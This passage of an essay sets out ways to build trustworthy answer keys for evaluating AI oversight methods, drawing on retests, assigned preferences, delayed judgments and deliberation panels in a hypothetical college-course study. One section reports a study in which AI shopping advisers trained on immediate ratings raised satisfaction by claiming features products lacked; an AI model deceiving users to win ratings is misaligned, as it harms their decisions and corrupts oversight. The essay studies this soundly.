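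This ratio adjusts for people's inconsistency, since nobody can fairly expect a simulation to predict answers that people themselves don't repeat. But a perfect method can score above 1. In the course study, it would get 0.89 / 0.80, or 1.11, and pure guessing would get 0.63. In a 2026 revision that uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues report raw accuracy beside people's consistency. Simulations that draw on both interviews and survey answers reach 72.8% accuracy, while participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time two weeks later. They note that accuracy has no standard correction for unreliability, and they correct correlations instead. The formula for the course study works only because each question has two options. The questions in the original survey had 3.7 on average, so two wrong answers could differ from each other.

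The revision also gives a reason not to use simulated participants for the retest. When Park and colleagues ran simulations of 200 people twice, the simulations repeated their survey answers about 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the people themselves. An experimenter who estimated retest agreement from simulations would set the ceiling far too high.

### What a retest can miss

The ceiling of 89% depends on three assumptions: each participant's preference stays the same between the two occasions, the chance of an error is the same for every person and pair regardless of which course the person prefers, and an error on one occasion doesn't make an error on the other more likely. The scores also depend on the method's errors being unrelated to those in the key.

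Error rates almost certainly vary between pairs. Suppose participants have a firm preference in 60% of the pairs and choose at random in the other 40%. They would repeat all of the firm choices and half of the random ones, so agreement would again be 80%. But a perfect method could match only 80% of the key, because it would get every firm choice right and half of the random ones. If the errors are independent and no answer is more likely to be wrong than right, the true ceiling lies between the retest agreement and the figure from the formula, here 80% and 89%.

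Some judgments are close to random. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined ratings of the kind that developers use to train chatbots. One person had rated the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Excluding inconsistent raters can change the results, though. In a dataset of judgments about harmful content, the less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and excluding the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. If the course study dropped everyone who failed the retest, the answer key might represent a different kind of student. It is safer to drop pairs that most people find unsettled, as the pilot for choosing the pairs already does, and to report results with and without the inconsistent participants.

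People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which would violate the assumption of independent errors. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, set out three conditions for a fair retest: nothing relevant has changed, respondents do not remember the first question, and those who drop out are as consistent as those who stay. The first two conflict, because a longer gap gives people time to forget but also gives their circumstances time to change. None of the 9,472 respondents in the conjoint surveys reported noticing the repeated question, but a student who has spent five minutes on Spanish and bookkeeping will probably remember what she chose a week earlier. If a quarter of the second choices simply copied the first, agreement would rise from 80% to 85%, and the estimated ceiling from 89% to 92%, even though the key would be no better.

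A mismatch can also be a real change of mind. The student's employer may have withdrawn its offer to pay for bookkeeping, in which case both of her choices were right when she made them. Two choices can't distinguish this from a slip, but a third helps somewhat. The first and third choices should agree as often as the first and second if the mismatches are all independent errors, and less often if people are gradually changing their minds. Existing surveys suggest that slips are the more common cause, at least over short periods. When Clayton and colleagues waited about a week before repeating a choice between political candidates, 79.5% of answers matched, about as many as in the surveys that waited only moments.

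People can be inconsistent even when they know which option is better for them. Jenke and King found that, on average across 53 surveys, 23% of respondents changed their answer when asked the same two-option question again. In eight further experiments, they told respondents how likely each of two hypothetical candidates was to be the better one. In one version, Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better, and respondents voted for four offices. Anyone who wanted the best chance of a good result would have picked A all four times. Across the eight experiments, about half of the respondents mixed their choices instead.

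The formula therefore can't distinguish a mild preference from a firm one reported with occasional errors. A student who leans toward Spanish and picks it 89% of the time produces the same retest agreement as one who firmly wants Spanish but picks bookkeeping by mistake 11% of the time. The first student's bookkeeping choices may accurately reflect that she would be content with either.

The most serious gap in the retest is that it can't detect bias that repeats. If the page about bookkeeping always opens with salary figures, it may push the same people toward bookkeeping both times, and their answers will match. Jenke and King give the example of adding the word "baby" to a question about abortion. The word could change many answers, but it would change them on both occasions, so consistency would stay about the same. Differences in interpretation also repeat. Ghafouri and colleagues point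 out that a person who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, even if the researchers meant something else. One student in the course study might read "Which of these courses do you want to take?" as a question about enjoyment, and another as a question about her career. The experimenter can check for this by asking a few participants how they understood the question.

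### Independence from the treatment

Even if an answer key is repeatable, its content could still come from the AI system. To test for this, the experimenter randomly assigns people to different treatments and compares their final choices. The assignment gap is the difference in the answer key between the groups. Because assignment is random, a gap larger than chance would produce means the treatment changed the key.

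Suppose another 400 people join a second pilot. Everyone fills in a form about their work and interests, and the AI system uses it to recommend one course from each pair. The experimenter shows the recommendations to only a random half of the group. A week later, everybody reads the same pages and arguments and makes their final choices without the AI system. These choices match the recommendations 62% of the time among people who saw them and 54% of the time among people who didn't, so the assignment gap is 8 points.

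An experimenter who had shown everyone the recommendations would have reported that the AI system picked the preferred course 62% of the time. But 8 of those points came from showing people the advice. The 54% from the group that didn't see the advice is a fairer score, because those people formed their preferences without the system. Noise in people's answers also hides part of the advice's effect. With retest agreement of 80%, a gap of 8 points corresponds to a shift of about 10 points in people's stable preferences.

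An experimenter can withhold a recommendation from participants because the system can produce it without their involvement. A method that depends on conversation can't be withheld this way. The experimenter can still compare the final choices of people who used the method with those of people who had no AI help, and can lengthen the interval or strengthen the opposing arguments if the choices differ too much. Other parts of an experiment can also make the final choices differ, such as giving participants one of the courses or pairing a strong debater with a weak one.

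A gap does not show that the treatment made the key worse, because the advice may have drawn a student's attention to something she cares about and would otherwise have overlooked. This explanation is weaker if the pages she reads before her last choice already contain every relevant fact, though the advice may still have led her to think about those facts for longer. The experimenter knows only that her answer depended on whether she saw the advice, so the key can't serve as an independent standard for judging that advice.

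A measured gap of zero needs as much care, because a small pilot may have too few people in each group to reveal a difference. The experimenter should decide in advance how large a gap would be tolerable, then run an equivalence test, which the key passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With 200 people in each group making ten choices each, a 90% interval extends about 2.6 percentage points either side of the estimate, or further if each person's choices are correlated. A pilot of this size could rule out a gap of 3 points only if the estimate were very close to zero.

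Park and colleagues show how much stricter this is than checking for general resemblance. They compared the effects of five social science experiments on people with the effects on simulations of the same people. For simulations that used interviews and surveys, effect sizes correlated at 0.92 with the human ones. Yet none of the simulations run on Claude Opus 5.5 passed an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations on any of the five experiments. The best of them typically exaggerated the effects about fivefold. An experimenter who used simulated students to plan the second pilot would therefore recruit far too few real ones. In the four experiments with clear human effects, the interview-based simulations implied that 3 to 20 people per condition would be enough, when the human results called for 21 to 145.

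Even a gap that is truly zero leaves several possibilities open:

- **Opposite effects may cancel out.** The advice might persuade some students and annoy an equal number into choosing the other course. The key would then have changed for many individuals but not on average. Comparing groups defined in advance, such as people who trust AI systems and people who don't, would reveal some of this.
- **Both groups may have been influenced equally.** If one group chats with the AI system and the other watches it debate, a zero gap means that the two methods moved the key by the same amount. Only a group without AI help can show whether that amount was zero.
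- **The key may be worthless.** If participants tossed coins for their last choices, the advice could not affect the results. The coin tosses would fail the retest, but a participant who always picked the course with the shorter title would pass both checks.

### Calibration on assigned preferences

An experimenter who knew which course each participant ought to pick would immediately spot choices based on title length. The experimenter can know the right answer by giving each participant a goal, called an assigned preference.

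The method comes from experimental economics. Vernon Smith wanted to know whether markets reach the prices that theory predicts. Those prices depend on how much buyers and sellers value the goods, which Smith could not observe, so he assigned the values himself, a method he called induced value. In a typical experiment, each buyer privately learns what the experimenter will pay for a unit of an otherwise worthless good. A buyer who is promised $5 for a unit and buys it for $3 keeps $2.

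Induced values work only if people want more of the reward and understand how their choices affect how much they get. A fixed fee for turning up induces no preference among the options. The reward must also be large enough to outweigh other motives, including the wish to avoid effort.

In the course study, some pilot participants could receive a card instead of a place on a course. One card pays £50 for conversation practice and £40 for a certificate, and deducts £20 for each evening a week. These amounts are the earlier student's values at £10 a point, so Spanish pays £10 and bookkeeping pays £20. The participant goes through the whole procedure, from the snap judgment to the last choice, and receives whatever the chosen course pays. The experimenter can then measure how often the last choice is correct, not just how often people repeat it.

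The cards can also reveal a bias that a retest would miss. Suppose participants choose correctly 97% of the time when their card favours bookkeeping, but only 85% when it favours Spanish. If the sums at stake and the difficulty of the pairs are the same, the pages or arguments are probably biasing people toward bookkeeping.

Researchers can also compare retest agreement with and without cards. Suppose people with cards repeat 92% of their choices, and people choosing for themselves repeat 80%. Misread pages and careless clicks are unlikely to explain all of the difference, since both groups make these mistakes. Much of it probably comes from having to work out how much each feature of a course matters, the one task the cards remove. The comparison is not exact, because people may pay closer attention when a wrong answer costs them £10.

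Researchers who build AI assistants now run similar tests without human participants. They give a list of preferences to a language model that plays the user, then measure whether an assistant can discover and satisfy those preferences. In *UserBench* (2025), the simulated user is planning a trip and starts with only basic requirements. It hints at a preference when the assistant asks about the right subject, or after several turns without progress. The simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) volunteers nothing and reveals each hidden detail once, when a question matches it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) reports that language models can generally uncover hidden preferences in such conversations, though their success varies greatly with the task.

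Some of these users are more flexible. In *AcCoRD* (2026), which covers shopping and travel, a simulated customer may accept a second choice, but reveals this only after the assistant reports that the first is unavailable or hard to satisfy. Other preferences come out only if the assistant mentions the relevant feature, much as a real customer might not think about a feature until someone brings it up. But the researchers wrote the second choice and the hidden preferences before the conversation began, so the assistant can discover them but not help form them.

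In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 plays a person whose preferences a robot assistant is trying to learn. The instructions are especially explicit that the profile is the user's "COMPLETE set of preferences", and they forbid the model to invent any others. If the robot asks about something outside the profile, the user must answer that it has no strong preference. A real student who had never thought about class size, however, might consider the question and discover that she wants a small group. *Beyond expert users* (2026) calls in its subtitle for agents that help people construct preferences as well as elicit them.

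Both the card and the profile provide a known answer because the experimenter chooses what the person wants. The £50 for conversation practice is a given fact, like the class times in the catalogue. In Lang and Forré's terms, the experimenter has fixed how much the person likes each feature, so only the facts and the arithmetic are left to get right. This makes the test another factual experiment, but with the advantage that it uses the same courses, pages and arguments as the real study.

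Passing this test supports only the claim that people who already know how much each feature matters to them can use this procedure to find the course that suits them. With a simulated user, a pass shows that an assistant can ask the right questions and act on the answers, but not that real people would give those answers. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), which trains assistants on simulated users, warns against treating simulation as a substitute for evaluation with real ones. It adds that even real users of a new kind of assistant may still be exploring, so their feedback may not yet reflect stable preferences.

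Failure is easier to interpret than success. If people cannot find the right course when a card states what every feature is worth, the experimenter has no reason to trust their final choices when they must work out those values themselves. If they succeed, the experimenter can move on to participants' own preferences, but should not assume the error rate will stay the same. A procedure that is 95% accurate with cards might be much less accurate for a student who is still deciding whether she cares more about speaking Spanish or about her free evenings.

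## Using delayed judgments as the answer key

A student who can't tell in September how much she would enjoy speaking Spanish can find out by taking the class. The experimenter can let her spend a term in one of the two courses, then ask her which she would rather have taken. Her answer is a delayed judgment. It draws on evenings she has spent in the classroom, which written information can't replace. But she has experienced only one of the two courses.

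### The design

The course study needs five steps:

1. **Record the snap judgment.** In September, participants choose from their ten pairs without help.
2. **Apply the oversight method.** They choose again with the AI system's help.
3. **Carry out one choice.** The college draws one pair for each participant and enrols him or her in one of its two courses.
4. **Wait.** The period is the same for everybody, and nobody sees their earlier answers or the AI system's advice during it.
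5. **Ask for a verdict.** Participants say which course in the pair they prefer now.

The question has to change at the last step. "Which of these courses do you want to take next term?" worked before anyone had enrolled, but a student who has finished beginners' Spanish may want bookkeeping next simply because she has already taken Spanish. The experimenter could instead ask, "If you could go back to September, which of these two courses would you want to take?" A satisfaction rating is not enough, because she might have enjoyed Spanish and still think bookkeeping would have been better.

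This key makes results less precise because each participant can take and later judge only one course. A study of 400 people therefore produces 400 verdicts instead of 4,000 choices. If a method matches the key 65% of the time, the margin of error is about 4.7 percentage points with 400 verdicts, compared with 1.5 with 4,000 independent choices.

The specification also calls for a delayed choice, but the student spends that week thinking. She gives both courses equal attention, and she can do this for all ten pairs. A term in a class teaches her different things, such as how tired she feels on a Tuesday evening, but only about the course she took. Even careful judgments of these two kinds can disagree, so the experimenter should say in advance which one is the answer key.

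### Two precedents

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, came close to carrying out the first four steps. They recruited 2,302 UK adults, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, then a widely used model. A control group talked to it about hobbies. The researchers also randomly varied how cautious the model was, how practical its advice was, and whether it could see personal details the participant had supplied. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned and reported what they had done.

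Of the participants who discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who discussed hobbies and also received advice. Access to personal details raised the first figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. Participants followed even high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time. A designer can therefore expect many participants to act on an AI system's advice, although these figures are self-reported.

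Acting on the advice brought no measurable benefit over chatting about hobbies. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood and mental health into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group, but the difference was gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than people who did not. The same one-point difference appeared among people who had talked about hobbies, so it may have more to do with the kind of person who follows advice. An experimenter who had compared only followers with non-followers would have concluded that the advice worked. Participants chose whether to follow it, so nobody can say how the followers would have felt otherwise.

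That study also had no group without a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) included one. Of its 1,400 US participants, some had 12 advice sessions with an AI system over three weeks, while others only filled in the first and last surveys. The course study needs a similar group to show how verdicts change over a term without AI advice.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used later judgments to train AI systems. Developers usually ask people to rate an answer as soon as they have read it. At that moment the rater has to predict how things will turn out, and the AI system's own answer influences the prediction. Liang and colleagues distinguish two values that a rating could reflect:

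Foresight value = the benefit the person expects, given what he or she believes after the conversation

Hindsight value = the benefit expected under a separate forecast of what will happen

An AI system can raise a rating given before the outcome is known by making the person too optimistic. Because real consequences are slow and sometimes harmful, Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the outcome and collected the rating afterward, a method they call hindsight simulation. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, the system cannot raise this later rating by inflating the person's expectations, as long as the simulated outcome does not depend on what the system told the person.

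The researchers tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. The adviser could see the features of three options, which were hidden from a simulated customer. When the researchers trained advisers on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but customers' results got worse, partly because the advisers claimed features that the products lacked. Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome improved the results.

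The researchers then tested two shopping advisers on 200 people. Participants received a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, questioned the adviser, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement, rated the service again, and chose to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
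|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings would not have shown which adviser was better, which is good evidence for waiting until people know the outcome. But the experimenters had assigned the requirement, and participants later learned a fact about the television. A student could learn through the same method that the Spanish class meets twice a week, but not how she will feel about that by December. If a language model wrote a diary of her term, the feelings in it would be guesses, so an answer key made of personal preferences has to come from someone who has taken the course.

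### The course not taken

If a student who chose Spanish over bookkeeping later says she chose well, she is comparing a course she took with one she can only imagine. Comparing her with a student who took bookkeeping does not solve this, because people who choose bookkeeping differ from people who choose Spanish.

The economist Steven Levitt found a partial remedy, which he describes in *Heads or Tails* (2016). A website tossed a virtual coin for people who could not decide whether to make a change, such as quitting a job, ending a relationship or going on a diet. Heads usually meant making the change. Levitt analysed 22,511 tosses and surveyed people two and six months later. After two months, people who got heads were 24.9 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people who got tails. For decisions that a separate group of people had rated as important, the difference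 was 11.1 points.

Since chance alone decided who got heads, the two groups were alike to begin with. Levitt could therefore estimate the effect of making a change among people whom the coin had swayed:

Effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

The estimated effect of making a change on happiness was close to zero at two months and 0.476 points on a ten-point scale at six months. By then, heads had made a change 21.1 percentage points more likely, which implies that the heads and tails groups differed in happiness by only about 0.1 points. The whole gain came from important decisions. The published version (Levitt, 2021) also reports that people assigned by the coin toss to make an important change were more satisfied with their decisions, a measure closer to the verdict that the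 course study needs.

The method has several limits:

- **It applies to undecided people.** Someone who is sure about bookkeeping will not let a coin choose Spanish. Levitt's participants were also mostly young, male and educated, and many were fans of his books and podcast.
- **The coin must work only through the decision.** If people who disobeyed it felt guilty, their guilt would distort the estimate.
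- **Obedient people replied more often.** Some participants had named a friend who could report on them. When the friend said that the participant had obeyed the coin, about 86% of participants completed the two-month survey, against 80% of those who had not. Levitt reckons that this could account for about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on behaviour.
- **It yields averages.** The coin can show that quitting made undecided people happier on the whole, but not whether it was right for any one of them.

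The last limit matters most for an answer key, because the key needs an entry for each participant. Levitt also left out choices between two new options, such as college A or college B, because the colleges differed from person to person. Every pair in the course study is a choice between two new options. The shared catalogue helps a little, because the experimenter can average over everyone who faced the same pair.

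### Coming to like what one has

The student's verdict on her own course may also be too generous. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) taught Harvard students to print photographs, then asked each to give up one of two favourite prints. Some could swap the prints over the next few days and others could not. About three days later, students who could not swap had grown fonder of the print they kept, relative to the one they gave up, than students who still could. Other students, asked to predict their feelings, expected no such difference.

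In the photography study, students knew before choosing whether they could swap, so the ones who could not may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert therefore ran a second experiment with art posters and told students whether they could swap only after they had chosen. Fifteen minutes later, students who could not exchange their poster ranked it an average of 0.7 places higher among nine than they had before, while students who could exchange theirs ranked it no higher. The groups had only 14 and 15 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If the effect holds for courses, the college's rule on switching would affect how much students say they like their class.

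Many more studies have tested whether merely choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. Psychologists took this as evidence that people adjust their preferences to justify a choice.

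Chen and Risen's 2010 paper *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* showed that the same pattern would appear even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose a student rates Spanish and bookkeeping 7 out of 10 each. Ratings are imprecise, and she may really like Spanish a little more. If so, she will probably choose Spanish, and will probably rate it higher the second time as well. Her choice is evidence of a preference that her first ratings didn't capture. To test this, Chen and Risen had some people give both ratings before choosing. The items these people later chose had already risen between the two ratings, before the choice could have had any effect.

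Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, reproduced the pattern in a computer simulation where participants' preferences never changed. They also pooled the four experiments that had properly corrected for this artefact and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations and no sign that unpublished failures explained it. Part of the original finding was a statistical artefact, but a moderate effect remains.

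The effect of choosing on later preferences may not extend to every sort of choice. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, used lotteries for real money. They first paired each target lottery at random with one that was plainly worse or plainly better, which determined whether people picked it or turned it down. People then chose between the target lottery and a new one, each of which had some advantage over the other. Those who had earlier picked the target lotteries chose them an average of 6.05 times out of 8, and those who had turned them down chose them 6.02 times. So picking something does not automatically make it more attractive. But the first choices involved no sacrifice, and the lotteries had exact odds and prizes. A student who gives up bookkeeping for Spanish does make a sacrifice, and she knows both courses only vaguely, so the corrected experiments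 on hard choices are a better guide to what will happen to her preference.

### How far receiving a course moves the key

Chen and Risen's objection applies to the course study too. If students who chose Spanish still prefer it in December, they may have liked it more all along. To measure the effect of receiving a course, the college has to assign places at random.

Suppose it does so for a large group of students who all face the same pair of courses. In December, 70% of the students who got Spanish say they prefer Spanish, compared with 45% of those who got bookkeeping. The assignment gap is 25 percentage points, which is how much receiving one course rather than the other moved the answer key.

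It is tempting to average the two figures and conclude that 57.5% of students "really" prefer Spanish. That would be right only if both courses pulled equally hard. Let x be the share who would prefer Spanish in December if they had taken neither course. If receiving Spanish raises that share by a points and receiving bookkeeping lowers it by b points, then:

x + a = 70 and x − b = 45

Average = x + (a − b) / 2

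There are two equations and three unknowns, so many different values of x fit the same results:

| Effect of receiving Spanish (a) | Effect of receiving bookkeeping (b) | Would prefer Spanish after taking neither (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 50% |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 20 | 65% |
| −5 | 30 | 75% |

In the last row the Spanish class is a disappointment, and taking it puts some people off.

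The experimenter can estimate x directly by making a third random group wait a term before taking anything. The economist Jack Knetsch did something similar in 1989. He gave some people a mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each group a swap. Of those who started with a mug, 89% kept it, but only 10% of those who started with chocolate swapped it for a mug. When a third group chose freely, 56% took the mug, compared with an average of 49.5% for the other two. Later researchers found much smaller differences when they changed the procedure, so the size of the effect depends on details such as how the experimenter hands over the gift. In the course study, the waiting group would supply a preference that neither class had influenced. But those students also wouldn't know what either class is like, and the reason for using delayed judgments was to draw on that knowledge.

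The 25 points also distort the score of an oversight method. If taking a course never turns anyone against it, then whichever course they take, 45% of students prefer Spanish, 30% prefer bookkeeping, and 25% prefer the one they took. Suppose the college always enrols students in the course they chose with the AI system's help. The last 25% will then approve of their choice whatever it was. A useless method that picked courses by coin toss would match the verdicts of all of these students and half of the others, and score 62.5%. If a separate coin toss decided who took which course, the same method would score 50%, as it should.

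A fair coin toss would give students little reason to choose carefully, because their choice would not affect which course they get. A weighted lottery is a reasonable compromise. The college gives students the course they chose with the AI system's help 70% of the time and the other course 30% of the time, and tells them so at the start. The experimenter gives more weight to verdicts from the smaller group, so both groups count equally. With this 70/30 split, 400 verdicts are about as informative as 336 from an even split. The lottery is acceptable only because a mistake about an evening course is bearable.

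Random assignment shows that the course changed people's verdicts, but not why. Some students will have discovered that they enjoy conversation practice, so their new preference is better informed. Others may have come to like their course only because they could not leave it. The experimenter can partly separate these explanations by following Gilbert and Ebert and randomly choosing who may switch courses in the first month. Both groups get the same lessons, so if students who cannot switch like their course more, the lessons did not cause the difference. The experimenter has to count students who switch as part of their original group, or the comparison will no longer be random. Another approach is to offer every participant two trial evenings of each course. They would learn less about a course than they would in a full term, but they would learn about both.

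### Luck, dropout and changed circumstances

A verdict in December also depends on things nobody could have known in September. If the Spanish teacher falls ill and a poor substitute takes over, students may say they should have taken bookkeeping, though Spanish was the better choice on the evidence they had. The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people judge the same decision more harshly when it turns out badly. Such bad luck averages out slowly because everyone in a class shares a teacher. With 400 participants spread over 60 courses, one illness could distort about seven verdicts. Running several classes of each course would help, as would also asking students whether the choice was sensible given what they knew at the time.

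Students who hate their course are the most likely to leave it, and perhaps also to ignore the survey. Suppose 100 people get Spanish and 80 reply, of whom 60 prefer it. The experimenter would report that 75% prefer Spanish. If all 20 missing students preferred bookkeeping, the true figure would be 60%, and if they all preferred Spanish, it would be 80%. The range is as wide as the share of people who are missing. Luettgau and colleagues lost about 5% of their participants in two to three weeks, so their range would have been about 5 points. Levitt received 13,935 surveys at two months and 8,159 at six, partly because the study ended before some people were due their second one. The course study should pay participants for the final survey whether or not they finished the course.

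People's circumstances are also more likely to change over a term than in the week between two rounds of a retest. The experimenter can ask what has changed and report the results with and without the people affected. If the waiting group changes its mind as often as the others, the changes are probably due to ordinary life events and the random slips that limit retest agreement.

### Whether the later self should decide

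Even with perfect measurement, it isn't obvious that the student's judgment in December should overrule the one from September. The philosopher L. A. Paul raised this difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as tasting durian, a pungent fruit, for the first time, teach people what something is like in a way that no description can. Others, such as having a child, may also change what a person cares about. Paul imagines someone who has the chance to become a vampire. All her friends who have done it say they love it, and that no human can understand. But becoming a vampire may have given them the preferences by which they now judge it. Their enthusiasm suggests that she would probably be glad afterwards, but not that she should want to become someone with those preferences.

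Paul suggests that people facing such a choice ask whether they want to discover what the new life would be like and who they would become. This may be a good way to choose, but it doesn't give the experimenter a standard for judging the choice later.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats the decision more like one made on behalf of a group, whose members are the person's past, present and future selves. Each self's valuation gets a weight, and the person should choose the option with the highest weighted average. Suppose the student now rates Spanish at 5 and bookkeeping at 6. If she takes Spanish she will come to rate it at 8, and if she takes bookkeeping she will come to rate it at 7. With a weight of w on her later self and 1 − w on her present one:

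Spanish = 5(1 − w) + 8w = 5 + 3w

Bookkeeping = 6(1 − w) + 7w = 6 + w

Spanish scores higher if her later self gets more than half of the weight. Pettigrew does not think that one set of weights is right for everybody. The calculation also assumes that 8 points mean the same to both selves, which is about as hard to establish as it would be for two different people. So the theory alone does not give the experimenter an answer. Someone has to choose the weights in advance, and the participant has the best claim to do so.

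Taking an evening course is usually more like tasting durian for the first time than like becoming a vampire. A term of Spanish will probably leave a student with much the same values and better information, and she would usually want that information to count. Her later verdict has less authority if she reached it because she couldn't switch courses. It has the least authority if the AI system steered her into a course that changed what she wants, because the system's advice would then have shaped the answer key used to test it. The experimenter can ask participants in September whether they want December's verdict to count, and ask again in December. Where the two answers conflict, the pair has no agreed entry in the key, and the experimenter should report how many such pairs there are.

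### A day, a month or a year

The length of the wait determines which of these problems is worst.

| Verdict after | What the student knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A day | At most one class | The AI system's advice is still fresh, and she may already be growing attached to her place |
| A month | Four to eight classes, depending on the course | She has not seen the end of the course or used what she learned |
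| A year | The whole course and some of its consequences | Dropout, new circumstances and fading memory |

A day is long enough for a student to calm down after a persuasive conversation, but not to learn much. Waiting a day doesn't avoid attachment either, since Gilbert and Ebert found attachment after 15 minutes. A year leaves time for later benefits, such as a certificate that leads to a better job. Levitt's estimates were near zero at two months and positive at six, which suggests that an early judgment can miss such benefits. But after a year, developers will probably have replaced the AI system under test.

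Waiting longer does not steadily reduce the AI system's influence on the answer key. The student may forget the conversation, although AI persuasion can last beyond the session. But if the advice decided which course she took, she has lived with the result ever since. There is little evidence on how long people stay attached to a choice they made. One team tested whether a choice still affected people's ratings three years later, but Izuma and Murayama point out that the control condition was a poor match after so long, and that the team did not report a significant difference from it.

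For the course study, the best time to ask for the main verdict is a month after the first class. By then students know what an ordinary evening is like, most will still reply, and few will have changed jobs or moved away. The experimenter can ask again after a year, including the waiting group, to see whether the first answers hold. Some courses, as bookkeeping might, benefit students only at the end. For pairs that include such a course, the one-year verdict should be the main one, and the experimenter has to name those pairs before anyone enrols.

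## Using deliberation panels as the answer key

A deliberation panel brings people together to discuss a case before they give a verdict. An hour of discussion, like a month of classes, can teach a student things she could not have learned from the course catalogue. Someone else may have tried to learn a language after a full day's work, or may ask what she would do with a bookkeeping certificate.

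Experimenters can use such a panel in two ways that are easy to confuse. The student can discuss the courses with others and then state her own preference by choosing one in private. Or a panel can discuss the student and decide which course she would want, but that decision is only a prediction of her preference.

### Deliberative polling

The political scientist James Fishkin designed deliberative polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time and good information. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. A survey organisation recruited 526 registered voters from its nationally representative panel. The voters rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10, spent a long weekend discussing them, and rated them again before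 going home.

Experts with opposing views checked the briefing papers, which gave the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. The organisers randomly assigned people to groups of about 13, which kept the same members all weekend. Moderators tried to cover the arguments on both sides and kept their own views to themselves. Each group agreed on questions to put to competing experts. There were no votes or shows of hands, and participants gave their final ratings in a confidential questionnaire.

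Democrats and Republicans started far apart on 26 of the proposals and ended closer together on 22 of those. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government-funded bond from 62% to 21%. A control group of 844 voters from the same survey panel answered the same questions without attending, and their answers hardly changed. So the weekend probably caused the shifts, although people who agree to spend four days discussing politics may be unusually open to changing their minds.

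Most of these changes did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later. Participants had moved a long way back toward their original positions, and their remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's. But a year after the weekend, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a lasting increase in political engagement.

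They also argue that people's return to their old opinions does not matter for public consultation, where the aim is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. An answer key has to meet a stricter standard, because a considered preference is a choice the person would stand by. If a student chooses bookkeeping after a discussion but wants Spanish again a few weeks later, the group's influence may have worn off, or she may have forgotten a good argument. To find out which is more common, the experimenter can give a random half of the participants a written reminder of the arguments before they choose again. If participants who get the reminder return to their post-discussion choices more often than the others, forgetting is the more likely explanation.

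### Groups that become more extreme

In some discussions, people become more extreme. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Members recorded their opinions anonymously, tried to reach a group decision on each issue, and then recorded their own opinions again. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives became more conservative, a pattern psychologists call group polarization.

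The legal scholar Cass Sunstein offers two explanations. Members of a like-minded group hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour, and they also adjust their opinions to fit in with one another. Private voting spares a student from announcing an unpopular choice, but by the time she votes she has heard the one-sided arguments and may have adopted the group's opinion as her own. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report that even anonymous opinions became more extreme and more alike.

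Deliberative polls have mostly avoided this. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) analysed 21 of them, covering 2,601 pairings of a small group with an issue. People's opinions moved by an average of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they were not just repeating their first answers. Opinions within a group became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but usually only slightly. Groups moved toward the nearer extreme in 45.4% of cases, less often than they moved away from it. They also moved toward the initial views of their male, better-educated or richer members slightly less than half the time.

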